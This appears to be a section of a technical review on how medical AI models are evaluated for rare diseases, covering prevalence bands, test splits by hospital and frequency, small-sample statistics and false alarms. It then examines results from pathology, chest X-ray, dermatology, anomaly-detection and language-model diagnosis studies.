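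Many diseases have no reliable prevalence band. Of the 780 diseases in the records that Jiang and colleagues used, only 372 had a documented band. Most of the diseases that Nguengang Wakap and colleagues analysed are known only from reports of single patients or families, and the researchers assumed that these affect fewer than one person in a million. Orphanet describes rare cancers and infections by the number of new cases each year, so they don't fit these bands. Prevalence also differs between regions. *Pareto-principle in rare disease education* notes that one disease can fall into several bands, and that some diseases are unusually common in populations descended from a few founders.

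The second meaning of rarity, how few examples of a disease a model learned from, probably affects accuracy more directly than prevalence does. Image researchers usually define rarity this way because they can count the labels in their data. Diseases that are rare in one sense are often rare in the other, but a disease can be rare in the population and common in a research collection because specialists have written about it so often. For language models, the number of examples is usually unknown. Jiang and colleagues don't claim to separate the effect of a disease's prevalence from the effect of how much has been written about it.

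How rare a disease is at a particular hospital depends on which patients doctors send there. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 1,000 patients from a Boston hospital and confirmed a rare disease in 145 (14.5%). Nguengang Wakap and colleagues estimated the share in the general population at 3.5% to 5.9%. Diagnostic codes would have given a lower count in Boston, because more than half of Orphanet's diseases have no direct equivalent in the coding system that hospitals use.

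The same disease can be common in one sense and rare in another:

| | Neurofibromatosis type 1 | Scoliosis (a sideways curve of the spine) |
|---|---|---|
| In the population | Rare | Common |
| In a data collection | Common: 405 of 10,374 patient records, when the average disease has 13 | Absent from the training labels of a 2026 X-ray challenge |
| At a hospital | Common at a specialist clinic, seldom seen at a small general hospital | Common at a spine clinic, seldom seen at an eye hospital |

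### Splits by frequency, disease and hospital

The X-ray challenge in the table shows the main ways to divide a test. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave competing teams 142,928 X-rays from the Spanish PadChest collection, with labels for 30 categories, most of them abnormal findings. The organizers tested the models on 1,400 other PadChest images that radiologists had checked. They reported results in bands by how often a finding occurs: in more than 10% of images, 1% to 10%, 0.1% to 1%, and less than 0.1%. Such bands are easy to make, but the limits are arbitrary, and a finding just above a limit can have nearly as many examples as one just below it.

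The organizers also held out six findings, so teams could not train on labelled examples of them: scoliosis, enlarged lymph nodes, air pockets in the lung (bullae), goitre, infarction and low bone density. Most of the leading models compared each X-ray with a written description of the finding, using networks that had learned to match images with text. This tests whether a model can deal with a disease it was never trained to diagnose. Models can do far worse on such diseases. Nguyen and colleagues cite a language model that ranked the correct disease first in 47.6% of outside cases when the disease had been in its training set, but in only 7.0% when it had not.

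Even when a disease's labels are held out, a model may still be exposed to the disease in training. The Spanish training images could include unlabeled cases of scoliosis, and other hospitals' reports used in training probably contained the word. A stricter test would remove every image and report of the disease from all stages of training, but this is rarely possible with a foundation model whose training data are not public.

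Researchers can combine the division by disease with one by hospital, which gives six groups of test cases:

| | Common in training | Rare in training | Absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training hospitals** | How accurate is the model on new patients with familiar diseases? | Were there enough examples to learn from? | Can the model recognize a disease without labelled examples, or at least signal that something is unfamiliar? |
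| **New hospitals** | How much accuracy does the change of hospital cost? | Does the change cost more when examples were few? | How does the model do when the disease and the hospital are both new? |

Comparing groups along a row shows the effect of having fewer examples, and comparing them down a column shows the effect of the hospital. The full grid can also show whether the two problems make each other worse. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% at the training hospitals to 84% at a new hospital for common diseases, and from 60% to 40% for rare ones. A developer who had tested only common diseases at the new hospital would have assumed the same 6-point drop for rare ones and expected about 54%.

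Few studies report separate results for common and rare diseases at both the original hospitals and new ones. One test of the pathology model Virchow was split by both hospital and cancer frequency. The X-ray challenge tested the 30 labelled categories only on Spanish images and used NIH images only for the six held-out findings, so it can't show how much accuracy the models would lose at a new hospital on diseases they had trained on.

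### Rare cases from referral centres

A grid is informative only if its hospitals differ in the same way for common and rare diseases, which is hard to arrange. Doctors send patients with unusual diseases to specialist centres, so researchers often collect rare cases there and common ones at ordinary hospitals. A difference in accuracy could then come from the disease or the hospital. A specialist centre's unfamiliar scanner may lower accuracy on rare diseases, while its thorough records and advanced cases may raise it.

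In the X-ray challenge, the organizers added the NIH images partly to include a different hospital and partly to supply more rare findings, according to their shorter paper, *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026). All three leading teams got a higher main score on the NIH images than on the Spanish ones. The main score is average precision, calculated for each finding and then averaged across findings. To calculate it for one finding, the organizers sorted the images from highest to lowest by the score the model gave them for that finding. For each image that showed the finding, they calculated what share of the images from the top of the list through that image also showed it, and then averaged those shares.

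| | Average precision, Spain → NIH | AUC, Spain → NIH |
|---|---|---|
| First team | 0.436 → 0.514 | 0.767 → 0.840 |
| Second team | 0.272 → 0.385 | 0.647 → 0.629 |
| Third team | 0.241 → 0.258 | 0.560 → 0.525 |

Average precision depends on prevalence, because a random ordering of the images gets a score roughly equal to the share that show the finding. The two sets had very different mixes of findings. Scoliosis fell from 80% of the Spanish images to 35% of the NIH ones, while bullae rose from 5% to 27% and enlarged lymph nodes from 3% to 19%. The AUC, which does not depend on prevalence, rose for only one of the three teams, so much of the apparent improvement may come from the change in mix. The NIH images, which came from a research hospital, may also have been easier. The organizers picked 159 candidates from written reports and kept the 79 in which radiologists confirmed a finding,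 which probably removed the most doubtful ones. Dong and colleagues therefore advise against concluding that the models had no trouble with the new hospital.

Written records have a similar problem. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that estimates from a first consultation whether a patient has a rare disease. The researchers searched published case reports for rare diseases and took further cases from hospital records. Case reports tend to describe striking patients, and their style differs from that of a busy hospital doctor. If most of the rare cases came from the reports, the program could succeed partly by recognizing the style. It detected 78% of rare cases both in its main test and in a separate set of 1,287 cases, but this is reassuring only if the rare and common cases in the separate set came from the same kind of source.

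Referral can change measured accuracy even when the equipment is identical. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined a large sample of diagnostic studies and found that higher prevalence went with higher sensitivity and lower specificity. *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013) also found lower specificity at higher prevalence, but no consistent effect on sensitivity. The mix of patients is a more likely cause than prevalence itself. Patients at a specialist centre have often already seen several doctors, so those with the disease may have clearer signs of it, and those without it tend to have something that resembles it.

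The best remedy is to collect both common and rare cases from specialist centres and from other hospitals. If a specialist centre also contributes common cases, researchers can compare them with rare cases recorded using the same scanners and record-keeping. Even a modest number of common cases would help, and they are easy to find.

### How many cases a test needs

Rare diseases supply few test cases, which limits what separate scores can show. If a model detects 18 of 20 patients with a disease, its measured sensitivity is 90%. The simple formula for a confidence interval gives an upper limit above 100% here, so statisticians use Wilson's formula for small samples:

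[*s* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *s* is the measured sensitivity, *n* the number of patients with the disease, and *z* is 1.96. The result runs from about 70% to 97%. The model might miss one patient in 33 or almost one in three. With three patients, even a perfect result is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 30%.

By the simple formula, estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 patients with the disease. If the disease affects one person in 100,000, a study would need every patient in a population of 14 million. Most diagnostic studies are much smaller. *Small-study effects and time trends in diagnostic test accuracy meta-analyses* found that the median size of 859 studies was 87 participants, including participants without the disease.

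More ambitious claims need more cases. Jiang and colleagues considered a system that endorses its first suggestion only for the 10% of patients for whom its confidence is highest. They calculated that certifying 80% accuracy among the endorsed suggestions would take about 26,600 patients with the rarest diseases. Their collection, drawn from the published literature, has 4,780.

In the X-ray challenge, a few images affected the ranking of the teams. If only one test image shows a finding, the average precision for that finding is 1 divided by the image's position in the sorted list. The scores for hydropneumothorax (air and fluid around the lung) were 1.000 for the winner, 0.167 for another team and 0.003 for a third, which are what we would expect if a single image had come first, sixth and about 333rd. The winner averaged 0.585 over all 30 categories, against 0.483 for the runner-up. About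 60% of that lead came from hydropneumothorax and emphysema, and the winner scored 1.000 on both.

The same problem affects the frequency bands. Dong and colleagues conclude that performance falls consistently as findings become rarer, but the winning model scored higher on the rarest band (0.826) than on the most common findings (0.734). The other five teams scored between 0.038 and 0.381 on the rarest band. The general trend is believable because it appears for all the other teams, but the rarest band is too small to show how well any one model performs on it.

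### False alarms

A test set that contains only patients with rare diseases can show how many of them a model detects. It can't show how often the model would raise a false alarm among ordinary patients, who vastly outnumber them. Take a disease that affects one person in 100,000 and a model with 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Among 10 million people:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
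| People with the disease | 100 | 95 |
| People without it | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |

Only 95 of about 10,095 alerts are right, or 0.9%. For half the alerts to be right, the specificity would have to be about 99.999%, which means a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take a test on about 300,000 healthy people with no false alarms. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb that if a model raises no false alarms among *n* healthy people, one can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 3/*n*.

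These figures apply to screening everyone. When doctors test only patients they already suspect of having the disease, it is much more common in the group tested, so more of the alerts are right. Looking for any rare disease instead of a particular one also raises the prevalence. Chen and colleagues' first-visit program had a sensitivity of 77.8%, a specificity of 93.5% and a positive predictive value of 81.8%, but about 27% of the cases in their data were rare diseases. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would be 67% at the 14.5% prevalence found in the Boston records, and between 30% and 43% at the prevalence of rare diseases in the general population.

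Researchers can therefore measure sensitivity on collected rare cases and specificity on a large, unselected group of ordinary patients, then combine the two for a given prevalence. Both groups should come from the same hospitals, to avoid the shortcut problem of the COVID-19 X-rays. In the X-ray challenge, every image used to test the six held-out findings showed at least one of them, so the results don't measure false alarms on normal chests.

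### Pooling diseases and comparing many of them

When each disease has only a few cases, researchers usually pool them. *MIMIC-RD* has 145 patients with 120 different rare diseases, so a separate score for each disease would mean very little. Pooling 50 diseases with four patients each gives 200 cases, enough for a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points at 80% accuracy. But a model could score 80% either by being right for about four in five patients with every disease, or by always being right about 40 of the diseases and always wrong about the other ten. In the second case, the pooled score would be misleading for patients with one of those ten diseases.

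Patients with the same disease also tend to get similar results, so they add less information than the same number with different diseases. If researchers want to draw conclusions about rare diseases beyond those in the test, the effective number of cases is roughly

*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

where *m* is the number of patients per disease and ρ is the correlation between their results. With four patients per disease and a correlation of 0.5, 200 cases are worth only 80, and the margin grows to almost 9 points. Pooling diseases that look alike or affect the same organ makes the average easier to interpret. Publishing the count for each disease, such as three right out of four, lets others regroup the results.

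Another problem is that the best and worst of many small results can be due to chance. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 50% on each of 90 rare diseases, and the test has four patients per disease. The chance of getting all four right is 1 in 16, and so is the chance of getting all four wrong. On average, the model will score 100% on between five and six diseases and 0% on as many others.

Significance tests don't solve this unless they allow for the number of comparisons. If researchers compare two equally good models on 90 diseases and accept a 5% risk of error each time, they should expect four or five false differences. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is 99%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which lowers the limit for each to about 0.06%, but when a disease has only a handful of patients, almost no real difference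 would meet that limit. Researchers usually do better to name one or two main comparisons in advance, such as the accuracy of both models on all the rare diseases together, and treat the results for single diseases as leads for further study.

### Decisions to make before the test

Researchers who choose groups and measures after seeing the results can pick the ones that favour their model, even without meaning to. Opitz found that researchers often give weak reasons, or none, for their choice of measure. The organizers of the X-ray challenge had announced that they would rank teams by average precision, with equal weight for each finding. According to *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026), by one of the teams, equal weighting keeps progress on frequent findings from dominating the score. If the ranking had used F1, the third-placed team would have come first,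 with 0.450 against the winner's 0.352. The organizers also limited each team to five final submissions and showed no results until the end, so that nobody could tune a model to the test images.

The definition of rarity matters just as much. When Jiang and colleagues counted diseases of unknown prevalence among the less rare ones, language models were right about 19% of the time in that group. When they moved the unknown diseases to a separate group, accuracy on the remaining less rare diseases was 37% to 41%, which made the fall in accuracy on the rarest diseases look much steeper. The separate group is the better choice because a disease of unknown prevalence may well be very rare, but readers can trust the comparison more if the researchers set the rule before the test.

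Nguyen and colleagues preregistered their review with plans to compare types of system and types of input. Those comparisons left most of the variation between studies unexplained, so the reviewers also looked at how many very rare diseases each test collection contained. Accuracy was lower in collections with more very rare diseases. The reviewers labelled this analysis exploratory and called for new tests that separate diseases by prevalence from the start.

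A plan for such a test would state the source and date of the prevalence figures, the limits of each group, the diseases held out of training, and the rule for diseases of unknown prevalence. It would also set the threshold for raising an alert, the main measure and average, and the minimum number of cases needed to report a percentage. If that minimum were 20, for example, researchers would report the result for a disease with three patients as "two of three" rather than 67%.

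## Common, rare and never-seen diseases in tests of image models

The test of the pathology model Virchow is one of the few that vary both the hospital and the rarity of the disease. In *A foundation model for clinical-grade computational pathology and rare cancers detection*, Vorontsov, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) pretrained the model's encoder without labels on about 1.5 million slides from one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. They then used 89,417 slides from the same hospital to train and tune a classifier that predicts whether a tissue specimen contains cancer. It does not identify the type of cancer, which would be harder.

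The test had 6,142 specimens, all from new patients. The New York hospital supplied 3,033, and other hospitals around the world had sent the remaining 3,109 there for consultation. The researchers called a cancer rare if fewer than 15 in 100,000 Americans develop it each year. By this standard, cancers of the liver, stomach, brain, ovary, cervix, testis and bone are rare, and the other nine types in the test are common. Few doctors at a cancer centre would consider stomach cancer unusual, so these results apply to much more familiar diseases than most in Orphanet.

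### Virchow on rare cancers and outside slides

Virchow's AUC was 0.950 over all 16 cancers and 0.937 on the seven rare ones. The gap between common and rare cancers is probably a little wider than these figures suggest, because rare cancers supplied 42% of the specimens in the overall score. Vorontsov and colleagues also trained the same kind of classifier on three other encoders:

| | All cancers | Cervix | Bone |
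|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 0.950 | 0.875 | 0.841 |
| UNI | 0.940 | 0.830 | 0.813 |
| Phikon | 0.932 | 0.810 | 0.822 |
| CTransPath | 0.907 | 0.753 | 0.728 |

The best and worst encoders differ in AUC by 0.043 over all cancers, but by 0.122 on cervical cancer and 0.113 on bone cancer. A small difference in an overall score can therefore hide a large one on a rare disease. The rate of false alarms is also hard to judge from AUC alone. At a threshold that caught 95% of cancers, Virchow's specificity was 72.5%, so it flagged more than a quarter of the specimens without cancer.

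Among the rare cancers, only those of the cervix and bone had AUCs below 0.9, so being rare in the population doesn't explain their low scores. The training data included no tissue from the cervix, testis, or head and neck, but testicular cancer still scored higher than bone cancer, even though the training data included bone. One likely reason for the low cervix score is that precancerous changes there can look like cancer. A pathologist reviewed the classifier's mistakes on another set of slides and found that 53% of the false alarms were precancerous changes, and the cervix was one of the organs where they were most frequent.

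The researchers' preprint, *Virchow* (2023), reports the same figures for rare, cervical and bone cancers, and an almost identical overall AUC of 0.949. It also reports an AUC of 0.938 on the New York specimens and one 0.006 lower on outside specimens. The text of the published version omits this difference and describes the two results as similar, with a warning that AUCs from different subsets can't be compared exactly.

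### How different the outside slides were

A loss of 0.006 is very small, especially as doctors tend to ask for a second opinion on difficult specimens. But Vorontsov and colleagues don't state who scanned the outside slides, and hospitals often send glass slides rather than scans for a consultation. If the New York hospital scanned them on its own machines, the test covered other laboratories' cutting and staining but not their scanners.

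As in the pneumonia experiment, the preprint's AUC for all specimens together (0.949) is higher than its AUC for either the New York specimens (0.938) or the outside ones (0.932). The two other encoders in the preprint show the same pattern. The reason may again be that the disease was more common in one source than in the other. An AUC of 0.93 to 0.94 is a better guide than 0.95 to how well the classifier works within one group of specimens, though the difference doesn't prove that the classifier used the source as a shortcut.

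The seven rare cancers had an average of 371 specimens each, including those without cancer. For liver cancer, there were 200 specimens with cancer and 200 without. If bone cancer had the same numbers, the 95% confidence interval for its AUC of 0.841 would run from about 0.80 to 0.88, so bone cancer seems harder for the model. If only half of those specimens came from outside hospitals, the interval for the outside specimens would be about 0.11 wide, too wide to detect a modest drop in AUC on one cancer.

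Vorontsov and colleagues report results for rare cancers and for outside specimens, but not for rare cancers among the outside specimens. The small average loss on outside specimens limits how bad the missing result could be. If AUCs averaged like accuracies and the mix of cancers was similar in the inside and outside specimens, a loss confined to the rare cancers could average only about 0.014. But each rare cancer supplied only about 6% of the specimens, so the AUC for a single one could have fallen by 0.10 without making the overall average loss any larger than it was.

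### Naming rare cancers, and larger models

In *Towards a General-Purpose Foundation Model for Computational Pathology*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested their own model, UNI, on the harder task of naming the cancer. They used 5,564 slides of 108 cancer types, 90 of them rare, with at least 20 slides of each type. When they grouped the types into 43 broader ones, the correct answer was among UNI's top five predictions 93.8% of the time. On the full list of 108, UNI's top-five accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher than the next-best encoder's.

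These results are in-distribution, because all the slides came from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which also supplied slides for UNI's pretraining. The test set averaged only 15 slides per type, so one slide changes the accuracy for a type by almost seven percentage points. UNI's most useful result for rare diseases may be that it needs few labelled cases. On 30 types of rare brain tumour, a classifier built on UNI and trained on four labelled slides per type did about as well as one built on an older encoder and trained on 32 per type.

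Virchow's successor, Virchow2, was trained on about twice as many slides, which came from 225,401 patients at hospitals around the world, according to *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis*. The PathBench comparison doesn't include rare cancers, so Virchow2's good results there can't show whether the additional slides helped with them.

### Frequent and infrequent findings on chest X-rays

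The chest X-ray challenges divide findings by how often they occur in the data. *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025) describes the edition before the one with Spanish images. Teams trained models on 258,871 X-rays from the Boston collection, with labels for 40 findings. The organizers tested the models on 78,946 X-rays of other patients from the same hospital. Nine findings each occurred in more than 10% of the training images, and the rest were split roughly evenly between a medium-frequency group and a rare group.

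The organizers ranked teams by average precision because AUCs can look high when a finding is rare. The winning model had an average AUC of 0.847 but an average precision of only 0.281. Its average precision fell steeply from one band to the next:

| Share of training images with the finding | Winner's average precision | Expected from a random ordering |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | 0.567 | More than 0.10 |
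| 1% to 10% | 0.263 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Less than 1% | 0.136 | Less than 0.01 |

Part of this fall is automatic, because a random ordering also scores lower on rarer findings. Compared with chance, the model did better on the rare findings, with more than 13 times the random score, than on the common ones, with less than six times. It had learned something about the rare findings, but a doctor working down its list of suspected cases would still find mostly false alarms.

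With a cut-off of 50%, the winning model missed 15% of all the findings in the test set, but its average miss rate was 52.5% when every type of finding counted equally. It missed every blood clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism) and every infarction. Blood clots are hard to detect partly because they are rare and partly because they often leave no visible sign on an ordinary X-ray. Average precision for the 14 findings new to the main task that year, all of which the organizers describe as rare, ranged from 0.008 for the collapse of a lobe to 0.284 for rib fractures.

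To make up for the shortage of examples, the winners generated 100 artificial X-rays for each rare disease, while other teams gave rare findings more weight in training. The top four teams all scored between 0.125 and 0.136 on the rare band, so neither method had a clear advantage.

Wrong labels lowered the scores too. People checked the labels for 26 of the findings by reading 406 written reports. On average, only 71% of the labelling program's positive labels were correct, and for pneumonia 19% were. On the same 26 findings, the winning model's average precision was 0.371 with the program's labels and 0.519 on the hand-checked set, although some of that increase may come from a different mix of findings. Teams that scored well on the main test generally scored well on the hand-checked set too, but the team that came first on the hand-checked set had been third on the main test.

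The winner of the 2026 challenge had a much higher average precision, 0.585, but the increase doesn't measure two years' progress because the organizers also changed the test. They used images from a different hospital, had radiologists label them, and replaced some of the findings with more common ones. Results by band are even harder to compare because the rarest band had very few test images in 2026.

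### Findings without training labels

Both challenges also tested models on findings whose training labels the organizers had withheld. Most of the leading teams in both years compared each X-ray with a written description of the finding. In 2024, some teams used a language model to write the descriptions.

The best average precision on the five withheld findings in 2024 was 0.129, with an AUC of 0.741. The winner's average precision was 0.359 on abnormalities of the hilum, where the airways and blood vessels enter the lung, and 0.205 on scoliosis, but less than 0.04 on each of the other three. The winning team had searched the radiologists' reports for examples of the withheld findings and trained its model on them, so the findings were not really new to the model. In 2026 the rules excluded training examples as well as labels, according to *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification*.

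The drop from labelled to withheld findings in the 2026 results is larger than it looks when the results are compared with chance. The first row of the table comes from teams whose models did no better than guessing.

| | Average precision, labelled | Average precision, withheld | AUC, labelled | AUC, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.058 | 0.169 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First team | 0.585 | 0.432 | 0.926 | 0.807 |
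| Second team | 0.483 | 0.311 | 0.919 | 0.671 |

Guessing scores higher on the withheld findings because they were, on average, more common in their test images. The winner scored ten times as high as guessing on the labelled findings but only two and a half times as high on the withheld ones. The drop is clearer in the AUCs.

Choosing a threshold is also difficult, because a developer has no cases of the new disease to set it with. At the standard threshold of 50%, the winner's F1 score on the withheld findings was 0.118, lower than the 0.230 scored by three teams that ranked the images no better than chance.

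### Skin conditions missing from training

A model may not need to name an unfamiliar disease if it can flag the case as unfamiliar and pass it to a doctor. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested this with photographs of 14,427 patient cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. They treated the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each as common and the other 199 as rare. They split the rare conditions into separate groups, with 68 for training, 66 for choosing settings and 65 for testing. The final test had 1,192 cases of common conditions and 937 cases of rare conditions absent from the training data.

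The simplest method trains on common conditions alone and treats a case as unfamiliar when the model isn't confident in any of them. It separated unseen conditions from common ones with an AUC of only 0.721, because networks are often confident about things they have never seen. The researchers did better by giving the model examples of other rare conditions. Their network has an output for each of the 26 common conditions and each of the 68 rare training conditions, and its warning score is the sum of the rare ones:

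*p*(unfamiliar) = *p*(rare condition 1) + … + *p*(rare condition 68)

An unseen condition may not resemble any single one of the 68, but the network can spread its probability over several of them. To encourage this, training minimizes

loss = −log *p*(correct condition) − λ × log *p*(correct group)

where the group is either common or rare. With λ at 0.1, the AUC rose to 0.794. With λ at 1, it fell to 0.713, and accuracy on the common conditions dropped from 74% to about 50%.

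Training on a wider variety of rare conditions raised the AUC from 0.731 with 17 conditions to 0.774 with 34, and it was still rising slowly at 68. Combining five networks raised it to 0.830, the best result in the study, with 76.3% accuracy on the common conditions.

Even this system would be hard to use. To catch 95% of cases with unseen conditions, it would also flag 61.4% of cases with common ones. If rare conditions made up about a fifth of cases, as they do in the collection these cases came from, the system would send 68% of patients to a doctor as unfamiliar, and only 28% of those would have a rare condition. The model had also trained on patients from the same sites, so the test doesn't show how it would perform on photographs from a new clinic. However, in real use some rare conditions would have been in the training data, which should make them easier to flag.

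### Anomaly detection in stomach and colon biopsies

Anomaly detection uses no examples of rare diseases. The model learns what common findings look like and flags anything that differs from them. In *AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (2024), Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues applied it to stomach and colon biopsies. Ten common findings account for about 90% of these biopsies, and the other 10% include 56 diseases, many of them cancers.

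Their preprint describes two approaches. In the first, a pretrained encoder turns each small patch of a slide into a list of features, and a patch gets a high anomaly score if its features are far from those of even the most similar patches with common findings. The second, outlier exposure, resembles the method of Roy and colleagues but uses tissue from other organs instead of known rare diseases. For the stomach, a network learns to separate patches with common stomach findings from patches of prostate, kidney, liver and other tissue. To do this, it has to learn in detail what common stomach tissue looks like, so it should also separate a rare stomach tumour from that tissue. A slide's score is the average score of the highest-scoring 10% of its patches.

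The researchers trained and tested the models at the Charité hospital in Berlin with 1,973 slides of common findings and 200 of infrequent ones. They then tested them without retraining on 349 slides from a hospital in Munich, which used a different scanner. The AUCs for outlier exposure were:

| | Berlin | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Stomach | 0.950 | 0.945 |
| Colon | 0.910 | 0.859 |

The first approach did nearly as well in Berlin, with 0.949 and 0.898. The detector did best on cancers, which matter most. It missed two colon conditions, a harmless brown discoloration and a bacterial infection that appears as a thin fuzzy line on the surface. Pathologists usually need a special stain to see the infection.

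Some slides in the Berlin test may have looked anomalous because of their age. All the common slides dated from 2020 and 2021, but 74 of the 200 infrequent ones came from archives going back to 2000, and stains fade and laboratories change their methods. The Munich results make this less of a concern for the stomach than for the colon, although the Munich stomach test had only 28 slides of infrequent findings.

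The detector can save pathologists time only if it clears ordinary slides without missing unusual ones. The table shows the share of slides it could clear in Berlin at three levels of sensitivity. The last column leaves out the two colon conditions that the detector failed to detect.

| Unusual slides caught | Stomach slides cleared | Colon slides cleared | Colon, without the two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
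| 100% | 36% | 4% | 22% |
| 99% | 52% | 5% | 49% |
| 95% | 73% | 38% | 85% |

In LMU Munich's *AI in medicine*, Frederick Klauschen, one of the researchers, estimates that AI could diagnose a quarter to a third of cases automatically. For the colon, this is true only if missing the bacterial infection is acceptable. The result in the first row is also optimistic, because the researchers set the threshold on the same slides they were counting. Even if an independent test missed none of 200 unusual slides, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1.5%. A cleared slide would also still need a diagnosis from a second model trained on the common findings.

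Anomaly detection is particularly difficult at a new hospital because a model can treat an unfamiliar stain as an anomaly. If anomaly scores had been uniformly a little higher in Munich than in Berlin, the Munich AUC would have been the same, but the Berlin threshold would have cleared fewer Munich slides. Dippel and colleagues report the share of cleared slides only for Berlin, but they found that randomly changing the colours of training images and standardizing the stains were critical for transfer to other hospitals.

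*Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology* (2025) has since compared 23 methods on pathology images. It points out that this task differs from finding defects in factory products, an established use of these methods, because diseased tissue often has no sharp boundary with normal tissue.

### Whether common diseases predicted rare ones

The best and worst of the four encoders overall in the Virchow study were also the best and worst on both cervical and bone cancer. UNI and Phikon swapped ranks on bone cancer, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. This matches the results at new hospitals, where large differences between models tended to persist but small ones often didn't.

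Vorontsov and colleagues compared their general cancer detector with commercial programs for prostate and breast cancer from Paige, the company that developed Virchow. The specialized programs had been trained on far more slides of their own organ and did better on ordinary cases, with AUCs of 0.995 against 0.980 for prostate cancer and 0.992 against 0.985 for breast cancer. The general detector did better on a set of rare breast cancers and on two of four types of lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells that none of the programs had been trained on. Training on many kinds of cancer may help a model detect unusual ones more than training on many examples of a single kind. The evidence is limited, though, because the test included only 75 rare breast cancers spread over ten types.

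In the 2026 X-ray challenge, the two leading teams had similar AUCs on the labelled findings (0.926 and 0.919) but very different AUCs on the withheld ones (0.807 and 0.671). Comparing the teams only on labelled findings would have missed this difference.

Roy and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they trained eight versions of their skin model on the same data. The versions differed in their pretraining and in whether the rare conditions in the training data shared one output or each had its own. Each table cell shows accuracy on common conditions, then the AUC for detecting unseen ones.

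| Pretraining | One shared output | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 72.0%, 0.747 | 69.7%, 0.770 |
| A much larger set of photographs | 72.8%, 0.756 | 74.0%, 0.794 |
| Skin photographs, compared by image | 74.3%, 0.752 | 69.0%, 0.772 |
| Skin photographs, compared by patient | 74.4%, 0.767 | 70.7%, 0.788 |

Across the eight versions, the two scores were almost uncorrelated (about −0.16). Separate outputs always improved detection of unseen conditions but reduced accuracy on common ones in three of four cases. The researchers had stopped training each version when it was best at detecting unseen conditions, and in those three cases accuracy on common conditions peaked at a different stage. The version with the highest accuracy on common conditions ranked fifth of the eight at detecting unseen ones.

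## Common and rare diseases in tests of language models

To diagnose a patient, a language model receives a written description, either as notes or as a list of findings, and lists possible diseases, starting with the most likely. Researchers usually score these lists by Recall@k, the share of patients whose correct diagnosis is among the first *k* suggestions. If a model puts the correct disease first for 20 of 100 patients and in second to fifth place for another 15, its Recall@1 is 20% and its Recall@5 is 35%.

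The steps before and after the model runs also affect its score. Many researchers first convert the patient's record into terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of about 18,000 abnormalities such as "absence seizure", so someone has to decide which findings the model will see. After the model answers, another program matches the disease names it wrote to catalogue entries, and a wrong match can cause a correct answer to be scored as an error.

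### Accuracy on less rare and ultra-rare diseases

Jiang and colleagues gave lists of findings describing 2,000 patients with genetic diseases to language models and to two programs that don't use language models. Of these patients, 939 had an ultra-rare disease, meaning one that affects fewer than 10 people in a million. The "less rare" diseases affect at least 10 in a million, so most are still rare by ordinary standards. Eight of the language models were small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. The table shows Recall@1 for three of these and for the other main types of system.

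| | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| **Small models** | | |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| **Best of five medical models** | | |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| **Large models** | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| **Other programs** | | |
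| Exomiser | 21.2% | 13.3% |
| Matching program | 31.4% | 25.6% |

No small model scored above 4.6% on the ultra-rare diseases. Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were almost equally accurate on the less rare diseases, but DeepSeek was nearly ten times as accurate on the ultra-rare ones. A test on only the less rare diseases would not have shown the larger model's advantage.

Accuracy continues to fall within the ultra-rare group. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, another of the small models, correctly diagnosed 18.2% of patients whose disease affects one to nine people in a million, but only 0.4% of those with even rarer diseases. When the models' first suggestion was wrong, the correct disease was usually not in their top five either. Across all patients with ultra-rare diseases, the small models listed the correct disease in their top five for only 2% to 8%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked it first for 22.4%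 and in the top five for 26.6%.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's best score is slightly too high. With reasoning on, the model answered only 849 of the 939 ultra-rare cases, and the unanswered cases were harder than average. If those count as errors, its Recall@1 is about 20%. On the cases the model answered both with and without reasoning, reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points.

### A few famous diseases

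Part of the gap comes from averaging over patients, because so many of the less rare cases are neurofibromatosis type 1. A program that gave everyone this diagnosis would be right for 34.7% of patients in that group. If accuracy were averaged over diseases instead, it would score only 1.2%, because it would get one of the 81 diseases right.

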